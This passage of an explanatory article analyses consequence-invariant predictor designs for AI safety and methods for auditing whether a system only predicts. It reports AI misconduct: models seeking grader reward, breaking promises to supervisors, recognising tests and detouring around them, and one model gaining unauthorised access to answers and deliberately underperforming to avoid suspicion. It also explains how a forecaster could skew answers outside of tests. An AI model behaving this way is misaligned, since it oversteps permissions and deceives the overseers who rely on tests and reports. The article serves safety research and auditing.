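- **A predictor** Q is invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every question and every such σ. In the example, it must give the same probability for an inspection of gate A as for an inspection of gate B.
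- **A training score** J is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), where σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled one.
- **A training process** is invariant if a step from σQ to σQ′ is exactly as likely as a step from Q to Q′.

A score that rewards a predictor for the consequences of its forecasts fails this test. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but the board tends to inspect gate A after reading the first one's forecasts and gate B after reading the second's. A developer who wants gate A inspected gives the first predictor a bonus. After the relabelling, the bonus would have to go to the second predictor. An invariant score doesn't change under the relabelling, so it can't include the bonus.

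The honest posterior passes the test. If D stands for the training data and P₀ for the prior probabilities, then

P₀(σy | σx, D) = P₀(σy, σx, D) / P₀(σx, D) = P₀(y, x, D) / P₀(x, D) = P₀(y | x, D).

The middle step works because σ doesn't change the data and preserves prior probabilities. A predictor that answers 50 per cent to everything is also invariant, so invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy. Real networks will almost never be invariant during training, because their errors are asymmetric. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore require the score and the training process to be invariant, but not each intermediate predictor.

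### Steering a counter

The counter described earlier, whose chance of moving up depends on the forecast, shows what invariance rules out. Let z be the counter's position and q the released probability that it will move up, which can range from 0.25 to 0.75. Let η be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at each step.

As printed, the paper's rule moves the counter up if η ≥ q. That happens with probability 1 − q, so a forecast of 70 per cent would produce a 30 per cent chance, and only a forecast of 50 per cent would be accurate. But the example is meant to make every forecast in the range self-fulfilling, which requires the opposite inequality:

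the counter moves up if η < q, and down otherwise.

Suppose the counter starts at zero. Now replace every η with 1 − η and every q with 1 − q. Since 1 − η is less than 1 − q exactly when η is greater than q, every step up becomes a step down, and the whole path becomes its mirror image. This preserves prior probabilities because η is evenly spread, and because the paper assumes that the prior treats all possible released forecasts as equally likely. An invariant predictor must therefore give a step up from z the same probability as a step down from −z:

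Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z).

So its forecasts at 50 and −50 must add up to 100 per cent. Here are three predictors that steer:

| The predictor pulls the counter towards | Forecast at −50 | Forecast at 0 | Forecast at 50 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| 100 or −100, whichever is nearer | 25% | 50% | 75% | Yes |

An invariant predictor can't pull the counter towards 100 from both −50 and 50, because it would have to push up in both cases. It can pull the counter towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. It can also behave like the predictor in the last row, which would take the counter about 100 steps from its starting point within a few hundred steps. Without steering, the counter would typically be only about 14 steps away after 200 steps. If the harm were an extreme value in either direction, invariance would not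 prevent it.

More symmetry gives more protection. In a second example, the counter moves around a ring, and a random draw after deployment decides where it starts. Every position is then interchangeable with every other, so an invariant predictor must treat them all alike and can't steer towards any one of them. But few real harms have interchangeable alternatives. A flooded town and a dry one, for example, differ in likelihood and in many other ways. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call the dependence on such symmetries a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

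The protection is weaker still if only the training process has to be invariant. If the random starting networks are balanced too, training is as likely to produce a predictor that steers towards 100 as one that steers towards −100, but every run could still produce one or the other. With 1,000 interchangeable targets, the chance of getting a predictor that steers towards any particular one is at most 1 in 1,000, assuming that each predictor steers towards only one. To show that training seldom produces a steering predictor at all, the paper needs a different argument, based on counting dangerous predictors.

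### The safety bound

The designers first choose a harm, such as sabotage of the dam. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it with the guardrail in place would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The probabilities come from the honest posterior.

Training starts from a randomly chosen network. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues sort the possible starting networks into narrow bands by how badly they score. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. At any point in training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is a sum over the bands:

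P(dangerous) = Σ P(band) × P(dangerous | band).

In each band, the second factor is at most C times the share before training, and that share is at most R. The probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there are three bands, and C is 1,000:

| Training error | Dangerous share before training | Chance that training ends in this band |
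|---|---|---|
| High | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% |
| Medium | 10⁻⁹ | 9% |
| Low | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 90% |

R is 10⁻⁹, the largest share in the middle column, so the bound is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. Adding up the bands separately gives about half that. If C were 10⁹, the bound would be 1, which is useless because every probability is at most 1.

Training is supposed to lower a network's error, and grouping networks into bands by error accounts for this. The drop in error causes no problem if dangerous predictors are rare in every band. But if the best predictors tend to have goals that make them dangerous, R is large because of the low-error band. If training finds such predictors more easily than harmless ones with the same error, C is large.

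### How rare are dangerous predictors?

The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and a harm that occurs only if the predictor approves 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. Suppose that 1 in 100 predictors with a given level of error makes any particular one of these 10,000 mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

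If the network contained an inner optimiser, its mistakes would be far from independent. A network that had the goal of harming the users would make all 10,000 mistakes for that same reason. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that the number of mistakes is the same whatever their cause. The mistakes must still fall in exactly the right places, and training penalises each one as a departure from the honest posterior.

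But the cause does affect how often a random network has the right pattern. Suppose that simpler programs are more common among the starting networks, with each extra bit needed to describe a program halving its share. If describing a hidden aim takes 60 extra bits, networks with the aim are about 10¹⁸ times rarer than otherwise identical honest ones. That is rare, but 10⁻¹⁸ is vastly larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Having an aim might also make the network's reasoning simpler to describe. If that saved 60 bits, networks with the aim would be as common as networks without it.

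An appendix to the paper gives a geometric argument that dangerous predictors are rare. In the simplest version, a predictor's error points in a random direction in a space with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. A predictor is dangerous if an unusually large part of its squared error lies in a few harmful dimensions. If 100 of 10,000 dimensions are harmful, they contain 1 per cent of the squared error on average. The chance that they contain at least 10 per cent is below 10⁻³¹³.

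This figure depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect that number to be enormous, roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer. But a network answers all its questions with the same weights, so its errors on related questions tend to be correlated. If there were only 100 independent ways of being wrong, one of them harmful, the average would still be 1 per cent, but the limit on the chance of reaching 10 per cent would be about 1 in 1,400. According to the appendix, the estimate also weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the training score.

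### What does a small C concede?

The theorem only requires C to be finite, which is a weak condition because a share can't rise above 1. If dangerous predictors make up one in a billion of a band, training can't raise their share by more than a factor of a billion. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the further claim that C is small compared with 1/R.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that it is small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Training responds only to features such as the size of the network's errors and the direction in which small changes would reduce them. These could locate dangerous predictors only if they happened to be correlated with danger. The appendix separates the different influences in a more detailed bound for each band:

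P(dangerous | band) ≤ exp(K + K₀ + log N − S).

S measures how rare a harmful pattern of errors is, given the geometry, and N is the number of such patterns. K₀ allows for starting networks that are biased towards those patterns, as they might be if a simple aim could produce them. K measures how well the features that guide training can pick out dangerous predictors. If S is 50, log N is 5, and K and K₀ are both 10, the bound is e⁻²⁵, or about 10⁻¹¹. If K₀ is 40 instead, the exponent is positive, so the bound is above 1 and therefore useless. These numbers are illustrative too, since nobody can yet calculate the real ones.

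C is also small only in relative terms. The researchers expect K to grow roughly in line with the number of harmful mistakes that have to coincide. If 100 mistakes have to coincide and K is also 100, training could multiply the share of dangerous predictors by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The bound would still be useful if S were several hundred, but not if S were 50.

Assuming that C is small therefore takes for granted much of what sceptics dispute. Training might favour networks with aims even if it doesn't reward their effects on the world. Such networks might improve faster because a habit of setting subgoals in one subject carries over to the next. Training would then favour them through the ordinary score, which consequence-invariance allows. Consequence-invariance removes one strong reason to expect a large C, but the theorem doesn't show that C is small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues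 acknowledge this, describing the theorem as algebraic once its main condition is granted.

They also offer a weaker result that doesn't involve C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, so the whole system becomes as safe as it would be with a perfect predictor. But developers always stop short of the limit, and a low average error can hide rare mistakes that do a lot of damage. If a predictor is badly wrong on one question in a million, and each mistake adds 5 to that question's loss, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. The design therefore reserves a minimum share of training for questions about the chosen harm. This makes errors on those questions more visible, but the design doesn't specify how large the share must be.

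### Hidden beliefs and biased starting points

A network may also contain information that it can't put into words. Researchers call the task of extracting such information *eliciting latent knowledge*. For example, a pattern of activity in the network might track the fact that the dam is failing, but no statement that the network can score describes that pattern. The network's answer to the resident might then stay at 5 per cent.

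Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that their design forces much of the reasoning into intermediate statements, which people can ask about directly. Because training penalises inconsistent probabilities, one false answer would also need a chain of false supporting statements. They concede that beliefs with no verbal form could still influence the answers, but argue that the bound holds anyway because it counts harmful outputs whatever their cause. This is correct, but protection against such beliefs again depends on C × R being small.

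The bound is also defined relative to the honest posterior, which depends on a prior that could be biased. Suppose the prior assigned probability one to the released forecasts pulling the counter towards 100. The mirror-image future would then have probability zero, so the relabelling would no longer preserve prior probabilities. A predictor that pulled the counter towards 100 would count as both honest and consequence-invariant. A footnote in the paper describes such a case and concludes that any definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior.

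Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want a broad prior, for instance one that favours causal models with short descriptions and ignores what deployment would do. They think it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally select data that made the posterior steer events, and they do not analyse deliberate rigging. They also argue that if the posterior gives non-negligible probability to a hostile agent being behind some of the data, it would predict harm from that agent, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

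### Harms outside the theorem

The counting argument covers only harms that require large or numerous errors, but one wrong answer about the dam's foundation could lead engineers to skip a vital repair. In the chatbot example, 1 predictor in 100 could cause a harm that requires only one mistake, so R would be at least 0.01 and the bound would be of little use.

The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, people who use accurate answers to do harm, groups of interacting predictors, or agents that developers build on the predictor.

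Even for the harms it covers, the theorem measures danger by the posterior's probabilities. If the records contain no sign of a fault in the dam, the posterior will underestimate the harm an answer could do by hiding it, so a predictor that gave such an answer might not count as dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues separately assume that the system would be safe if its predictor matched the posterior exactly. That assumption needs its own check, because small risks from many answers can add up.

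### Training that does reward consequences

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. It might therefore strengthen *reward-seeking*, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines as actively reasoning about what would lead to high reward and acting on the result. He distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in ways the designers didn't intend. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a reward. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

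Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. They took versions from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training, and taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose the behavior the grader would reward more often.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Olmo 3 and o3 had different training, so the failed replication doesn't refute the result for o3, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

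In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, try to explain such differences. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. They tested the framework on several models and training set-ups.

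*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to show how variety could have this effect. In the model, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and both approaches improve with practice. The habit of working out what will be rewarded may carry over to every game, whereas a rule of thumb for one game is of little use in another. As the number of environments grows, this habit can come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start. The result holds only if reward-seeking helps on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills. The essay warns against taking the details seriously and calls for experiments on real language models.

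A small, steady reward for a trait can make it common even if it starts out rare. Suppose one attempt in a million involves reasoning about the grader, and each round of training multiplies the odds of such reasoning by 1.1 because it earns slightly more. After 145 rounds, half of all attempts involve it, so its share has grown by a factor of 500,000. Unlike C, which describes predictors across many possible training runs, this factor describes attempts by one model.

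Some evidence suggests that real training follows similar arithmetic. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its later frequency, although it could change dramatically during training. Predictions improved when the developers also considered how much reward the behaviour earned compared with the alternatives. Under a related equation, the average reward rises faster when the rewards for a model's attempts at the same task vary more. The developers fitted this equation to a single run, and its predicted gains for the parts of the reward across 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

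Consequence-invariant training removes rewards for effects on the world, but it still selects for accuracy on extremely varied questions. If the findings about variety carry over, a predictor could also develop a general habit of predicting which answer will score well. With correctly labelled records, the habit should bring little advantage, because the true answer scores well. It would help where the labels are wrong. If the data pipeline recorded the water board's false denial of a leak as a fact, a network that predicted the labels would outscore one that predicted the state of the dam.

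A predictor could also inherit reward-seeking from an existing model. LawZero plans to train its predictor from scratch, but a company might save money by converting a commercial agent into a forecaster. That agent might already have learned to seek reward, so the share of dangerous predictors at the start of training could be far higher than one in a billion.

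## How could anyone tell whether a system only predicts?

A company could convert a commercial agent into a flood forecaster and sell it as a pure predictor. Customers would see ordinary-looking probabilities whether or not it only predicted. A rule that a system must only predict therefore needs a way to detect breaches. An auditor could test how the system behaves, or inspect how its developers trained it and what they connected it to. Testing behaviour requires a definition of agency that experiments can check, and researchers have proposed two.

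### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. If it goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

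0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it goes left. Now suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and give the mouse enough trials to notice. A mouse that wants cheese starts going left. It also switches sides if the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the wrong way.

The same kind of experiment can identify the goal. Suppose a gate controller in a simulator adapts when engineers change how the gate affects the river level. Its goal might be the river level itself, or only keeping the town dry. The engineers could give the simulated town a perfect flood wall and repeat the experiment. If the controller still adapts, its goal is the river level.

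Suppose somebody rewires a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts to the environment, while the finished network is frozen and usually doesn't. An auditor who examined only the network could miss the agency in the process that produced it.

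A weather model is not an agent under this definition, because it would calculate the same forecast from the same pressure readings even if forecasts began to affect the weather. A flood forecaster is a harder case, since people react to warnings. In the earlier example, a warning led most operators to set the gate to high, which cut the chance of a flood to 5 per cent. If nine in ten operators in another town kept the gate on low after a warning and the rest set it to high, the chance of a flood there would be 27 per cent. An honest predictor that knows both towns should give these two figures when asked what would follow a warning. Its answers depend on the effects of its own outputs, so it is an agent whose goal is accuracy under a strict reading of the definition.

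The auditor can learn more from which way the answers change. A system that chose its answers to prevent floods would overstate the danger in the first town and understate it in the second, whatever the true probabilities were.

Kenton and colleagues also show how a design can seem safer than it is. Earlier researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But developers often build such models from records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the records would change, which would change the user model and, in turn, the recommender's behaviour. The recommender would therefore still be influencing people in a goal-directed way. An auditor could discover this only by checking how the user model was built.

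### How well does a goal explain its behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For one decision with k options, the score is

average of ln(probability that the goal-based model gives to the actual choice) − ln(1/k).

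The goal-based model assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and a level of skill, which the observer adjusts to fit the behaviour. For example, suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. It scores zero if it moves at random, and 0.69, the maximum for two options, if it always goes towards the cheese. It also scores 0.69 if it always runs away, because the cheese explains its behaviour equally well.

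A thermostat that heats the room exactly when it is too cold gets the top score with respect to the room's temperature. A weather model scores zero with respect to the weather, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. So the two definitions agree about the weather and disagree about the thermostat:

| System | Would it adapt if its actions had other effects? | Does a goal explain its behaviour? |
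|---|---|---|
| Thermostat alone | No | Yes, the target temperature |
| Thermostat with its designers | Yes | Yes, the target temperature |
| Weather model | No | Not a goal about the weather, though accuracy explains its forecasts well |
| Gate script with a predictor | Yes, if the predictor learns of the change | Yes, the lowest expected cost |

A high score doesn't prove that a system has the goal. Suppose an honest flood forecaster issues a warning exactly when a storm is coming, and the operators respond by opening the gate. The auditor could predict every warning by assuming the forecaster's goal is to prevent floods, even though it has no such goal. To tell whether the forecaster has that goal or only predicts, the auditor would have to change how the operators respond and see whether the warnings change.

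A low score can mislead too. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal and 16.8 when three did, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score also depends on what is measured. A system that aims at something nobody thought to measure may appear to have no goal. Any fully predictable system, on the other hand, looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model by the text it writes.

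### Showing a model its own bad record

An easier test needs only a prompt. The auditor fills it with examples of the model giving false or harmful answers, then asks a new question. A model that only predicts text should give another bad answer, because the examples suggest that the author is careless or malicious. An agent with good aims should answer well regardless of the answers it seems to have given before.

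Suppose that 5 per cent of authors are careless and give false answers 80 per cent of the time, while careful authors do so 5 per cent of the time. An ideal predictor would then give these chances that the next answer is false:

| False answers already in the prompt | Chance that the next one is false |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 80% |

An auditor could also test a model by showing it a series of small, local edits to a program and asking it to continue. A predictor should keep making small edits, while an agent trained to make programs faster may rewrite the whole program.

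Both versions test whether a model imitates whoever wrote its prompt, which is different from having no goals. An agent with bad aims would continue a bad record, and a clever one could imitate any record to pass as a predictor. But LawZero's Scientist AI should fail the test, by treating the earlier answers as things somebody said and still estimating whether the next statement is true.

### Paired questions and unlikely outcomes

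LawZero's paired questions, which ask both whether a claim is true and whether someone will state it, suit its design better. In the leak example, a system that distinguishes the two should give a probability of 75 per cent for the leak itself, but a much lower one for the board admitting it in its next press release. If the auditor adds that the board is about to apply for a loan, the probability of an admission should fall further, while the probability of a leak should hardly change.

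But a liar also has to keep track of what is true and what people say. A system with an interest in the dam could answer a thousand such pairs correctly and give a false answer only about the dam.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to be sure of a system's intentions, but argue that intention can be recognised statistically, because a system that aims at an outcome reliably produces something that would almost never happen by accident. For example, if every forecast were 50 per cent, the counter that moves up or down with the released forecast would have less than a one in a trillion chance of being at 100 or above after 200 steps. An auditor who found it there, and then saw it hover around 100 for another thousand steps, would have strong evidence of steering.

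Floods give much weaker evidence. If a dishonest forecaster raised the yearly risk from 5 to 10 per cent, the town would average two floods in 20 years instead of one. The auditor also has to name the suspicious outcome in advance, since any long record contains some strange pattern that nobody intended.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, who found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader, changed what the model believed about its situation. They used a language model to write thousands of memos, articles and transcripts set in an invented world. In one such world, the automatic grader used in training rewards single quotation marks in program code, while users prefer double ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote programs. If R is the share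 of programs that mostly use single quotation marks, the measure is

log-odds of R if the grader prefers them − log-odds of R if the users prefer them.

A positive result means the model follows the grader's preferences when they conflict with users' preferences. The conflict is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it, and write that way to please them. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because the model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test.

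The full experiment covered three matters of coding style and four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law). For each of four stages of o3's training, the researchers trained 36 copies and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever authority the grader was set against. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

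A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
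|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader in the documents rewards honesty, the late version looks more honest than the early one. An auditor who ran only that half of the experiment would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to slightly favour the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They also tested a gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests. On one matter of style, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with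 33 for the original model.

An auditor could adapt this method to a predictor by telling one copy that its developers retire forecasters that predict many floods, and another copy that they retire forecasters that predict few. A system that only predicts should give the same probability of a flood in both cases. If the copies disagreed, the system would seem to be adjusting its forecasts to avoid being retired.

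If they agreed, the result would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and the models did not always recall the new beliefs during a task. Agreement could therefore mean that the system has no stake, or that the training failed to change its beliefs. The evidence that reward-seeking grows also comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Only someone who can retrain the model can run the test, which excludes most customers.

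### When the model suspects a test

Models often reason about who is checking their work. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. At least some of these actions therefore came without written reasoning about graders.

A model that recognises a test can give the answer it thinks the testers want. When Højmark and colleagues put a grader's preferences and a user's preferences into a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote its code the user's way. Another model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

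A model's written reasoning would not always reveal such suspicions. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

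Even a large test can miss distorted answers if the forecaster can often detect that it is being tested. Suppose it distorts no answers when it detects a test and 1 per cent of them otherwise. If it detects a test 90 per cent of the time, only about 100 of 1,000 test questions could expose the distortion, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them will.

Forecasting systems are especially hard to test because auditors can score a forecast immediately only if the outcome is already known. A capable system can distinguish a flood in 1998, for which records exist, from one in 2040, for which they don't, so it could give accurate forecasts when auditors can check them and skewed ones when they can't. A predictor without aims would do no harm with this knowledge, but the test can't show that a system has no aims.

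### Good conduct in familiar conditions

An auditor could have a perfect record of an agent's behaviour, know exactly what it wants and know that it is honest, and still be unable to predict what it would do in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. It knows exactly how each treatment has affected patients, and it wants as many as possible to recover. Blood pressure also affects recovery. In the data, 40 per cent of patients recover with A and 60 per cent with B, so the AI prefers B. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different causal models fit all the earlier data perfectly, but they predict different recovery rates for these patients:

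| Causal model inside the AI | Recovery with A | Recovery with B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

Nobody can tell from the record which model the AI has learned. It makes the same choices under both until the new patients arrive.

Their Theorem 1 gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a choice. For two treatments and no other information about the patient, an observer who knows that blood pressure will be held at z can rule out A if

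P(z and recovery | B) + P(z and no recovery | A) > 1.

In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer can't rule out A. Neither term can be larger than the share of patients who had that blood pressure anyway. If the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the sum can exceed 1 only if more than half of the patients already had it. Behaviour in ordinary conditions therefore doesn't guarantee behaviour in conditions that used to be rare, which are often the ones that worry safety researchers most.

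If the AI learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice (Theorem 3). Uncertainty about the goal widens the range of possible behaviour further, since the AI may be pursuing something that usually, but not always, accompanies recovery. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range.

These worst-case results allow any causal model that fits the data, however contrived, but real systems may tend to learn simpler ones. An auditor can still make a good guess about how a system will behave. The earlier method of recovering a world model from an agent's choices also avoids part of the problem, but it requires setting the agent many tasks in the environment of interest, which auditors can't do for a disaster that hasn't happened.

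### Inspecting the training and the permissions

Some limits on a model leave evidence outside its behaviour. If a developer scores forecasts only against old records, there is evidence of this in the training code and in the data files, which end on a certain date. Both are much easier to read than a network's internal activity.

| Limit | What an auditor could inspect | What could still go wrong |
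|---|---|---|
| Training signal | The code that calculates the score, and the dates of the training data | The network picks up a goal although the score never rewarded one |
| Choice of version | A log of all saved versions, with the figures used to compare them | Managers prefer a version for reasons they don't write down |
| Memory | Whether the model can write to any storage that lasts from one question to the next | The user keeps notes and pastes them into later questions |
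| Tool access | Network permissions, passwords and logs of outgoing connections | People or other programs carry out what the answers suggest |
| Release of answers | The guardrail's thresholds and its definition of harm | The probabilities it relies on are wrong |

Some of these checks are simple. To check that a predictor keeps no memory between questions, an auditor could switch off any deliberate randomness and ask it the same question after many different sequences of other questions. The answer should always be the same. The auditor could also compare digital fingerprints of the files to confirm that the model in use is the one produced by the inspected training run.

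Planning depth is harder to inspect than the number of layers in the network, which is specified in the code. Experiments on latent planning show only how far ahead a model planned on the tasks tested.

Checking whether training was consequence-invariant requires inspecting the training process. Developers might keep a saved version of the model because it had low error on old records or, against the rule, because the town stayed dry while it was in use. The file is identical either way, so no test of the model could reveal their reason. An outsider has to rely on the company's logs and on someone having checked that they are complete.

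Inspection can establish that the developers followed the rules, but not that the rules produced a network without goals. Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness. An auditor who wants evidence on both questions needs both checks, and both require far more access than a customer normally gets.

### Drawing the boundary around the system

Even a perfect audit of the model could miss choices made by the larger system around it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common reinforcement learning design with two parts. A *critic*, which is trained only to predict accurately, estimates the reward each action would bring, and an *actor* chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Together, the two parts try to influence their environment, which is obvious in a diagram that treats them as one unit. But a researcher who drew the critic as the only agent would conclude that the system doesn't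 try to influence anything.

The water board's gate script has the same structure, with the predictor as the critic and a few lines of code as the actor. The predictor could have passed every test and inspection before the board bought it. The company that trained it can't tell from the questions whether a person or a script sent them. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, it doesn't see the questions.

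Somebody would therefore have to audit the whole installation at the dam. An engineer could connect the script to a simulated gate, swap the effects of "high" and "low", and describe the change in the predictor's input. If the script then chose a different setting to keep the expected cost down, the installation would count as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. The audit's result would hold only until somebody edited the script, gave it a new password or connected another motor.
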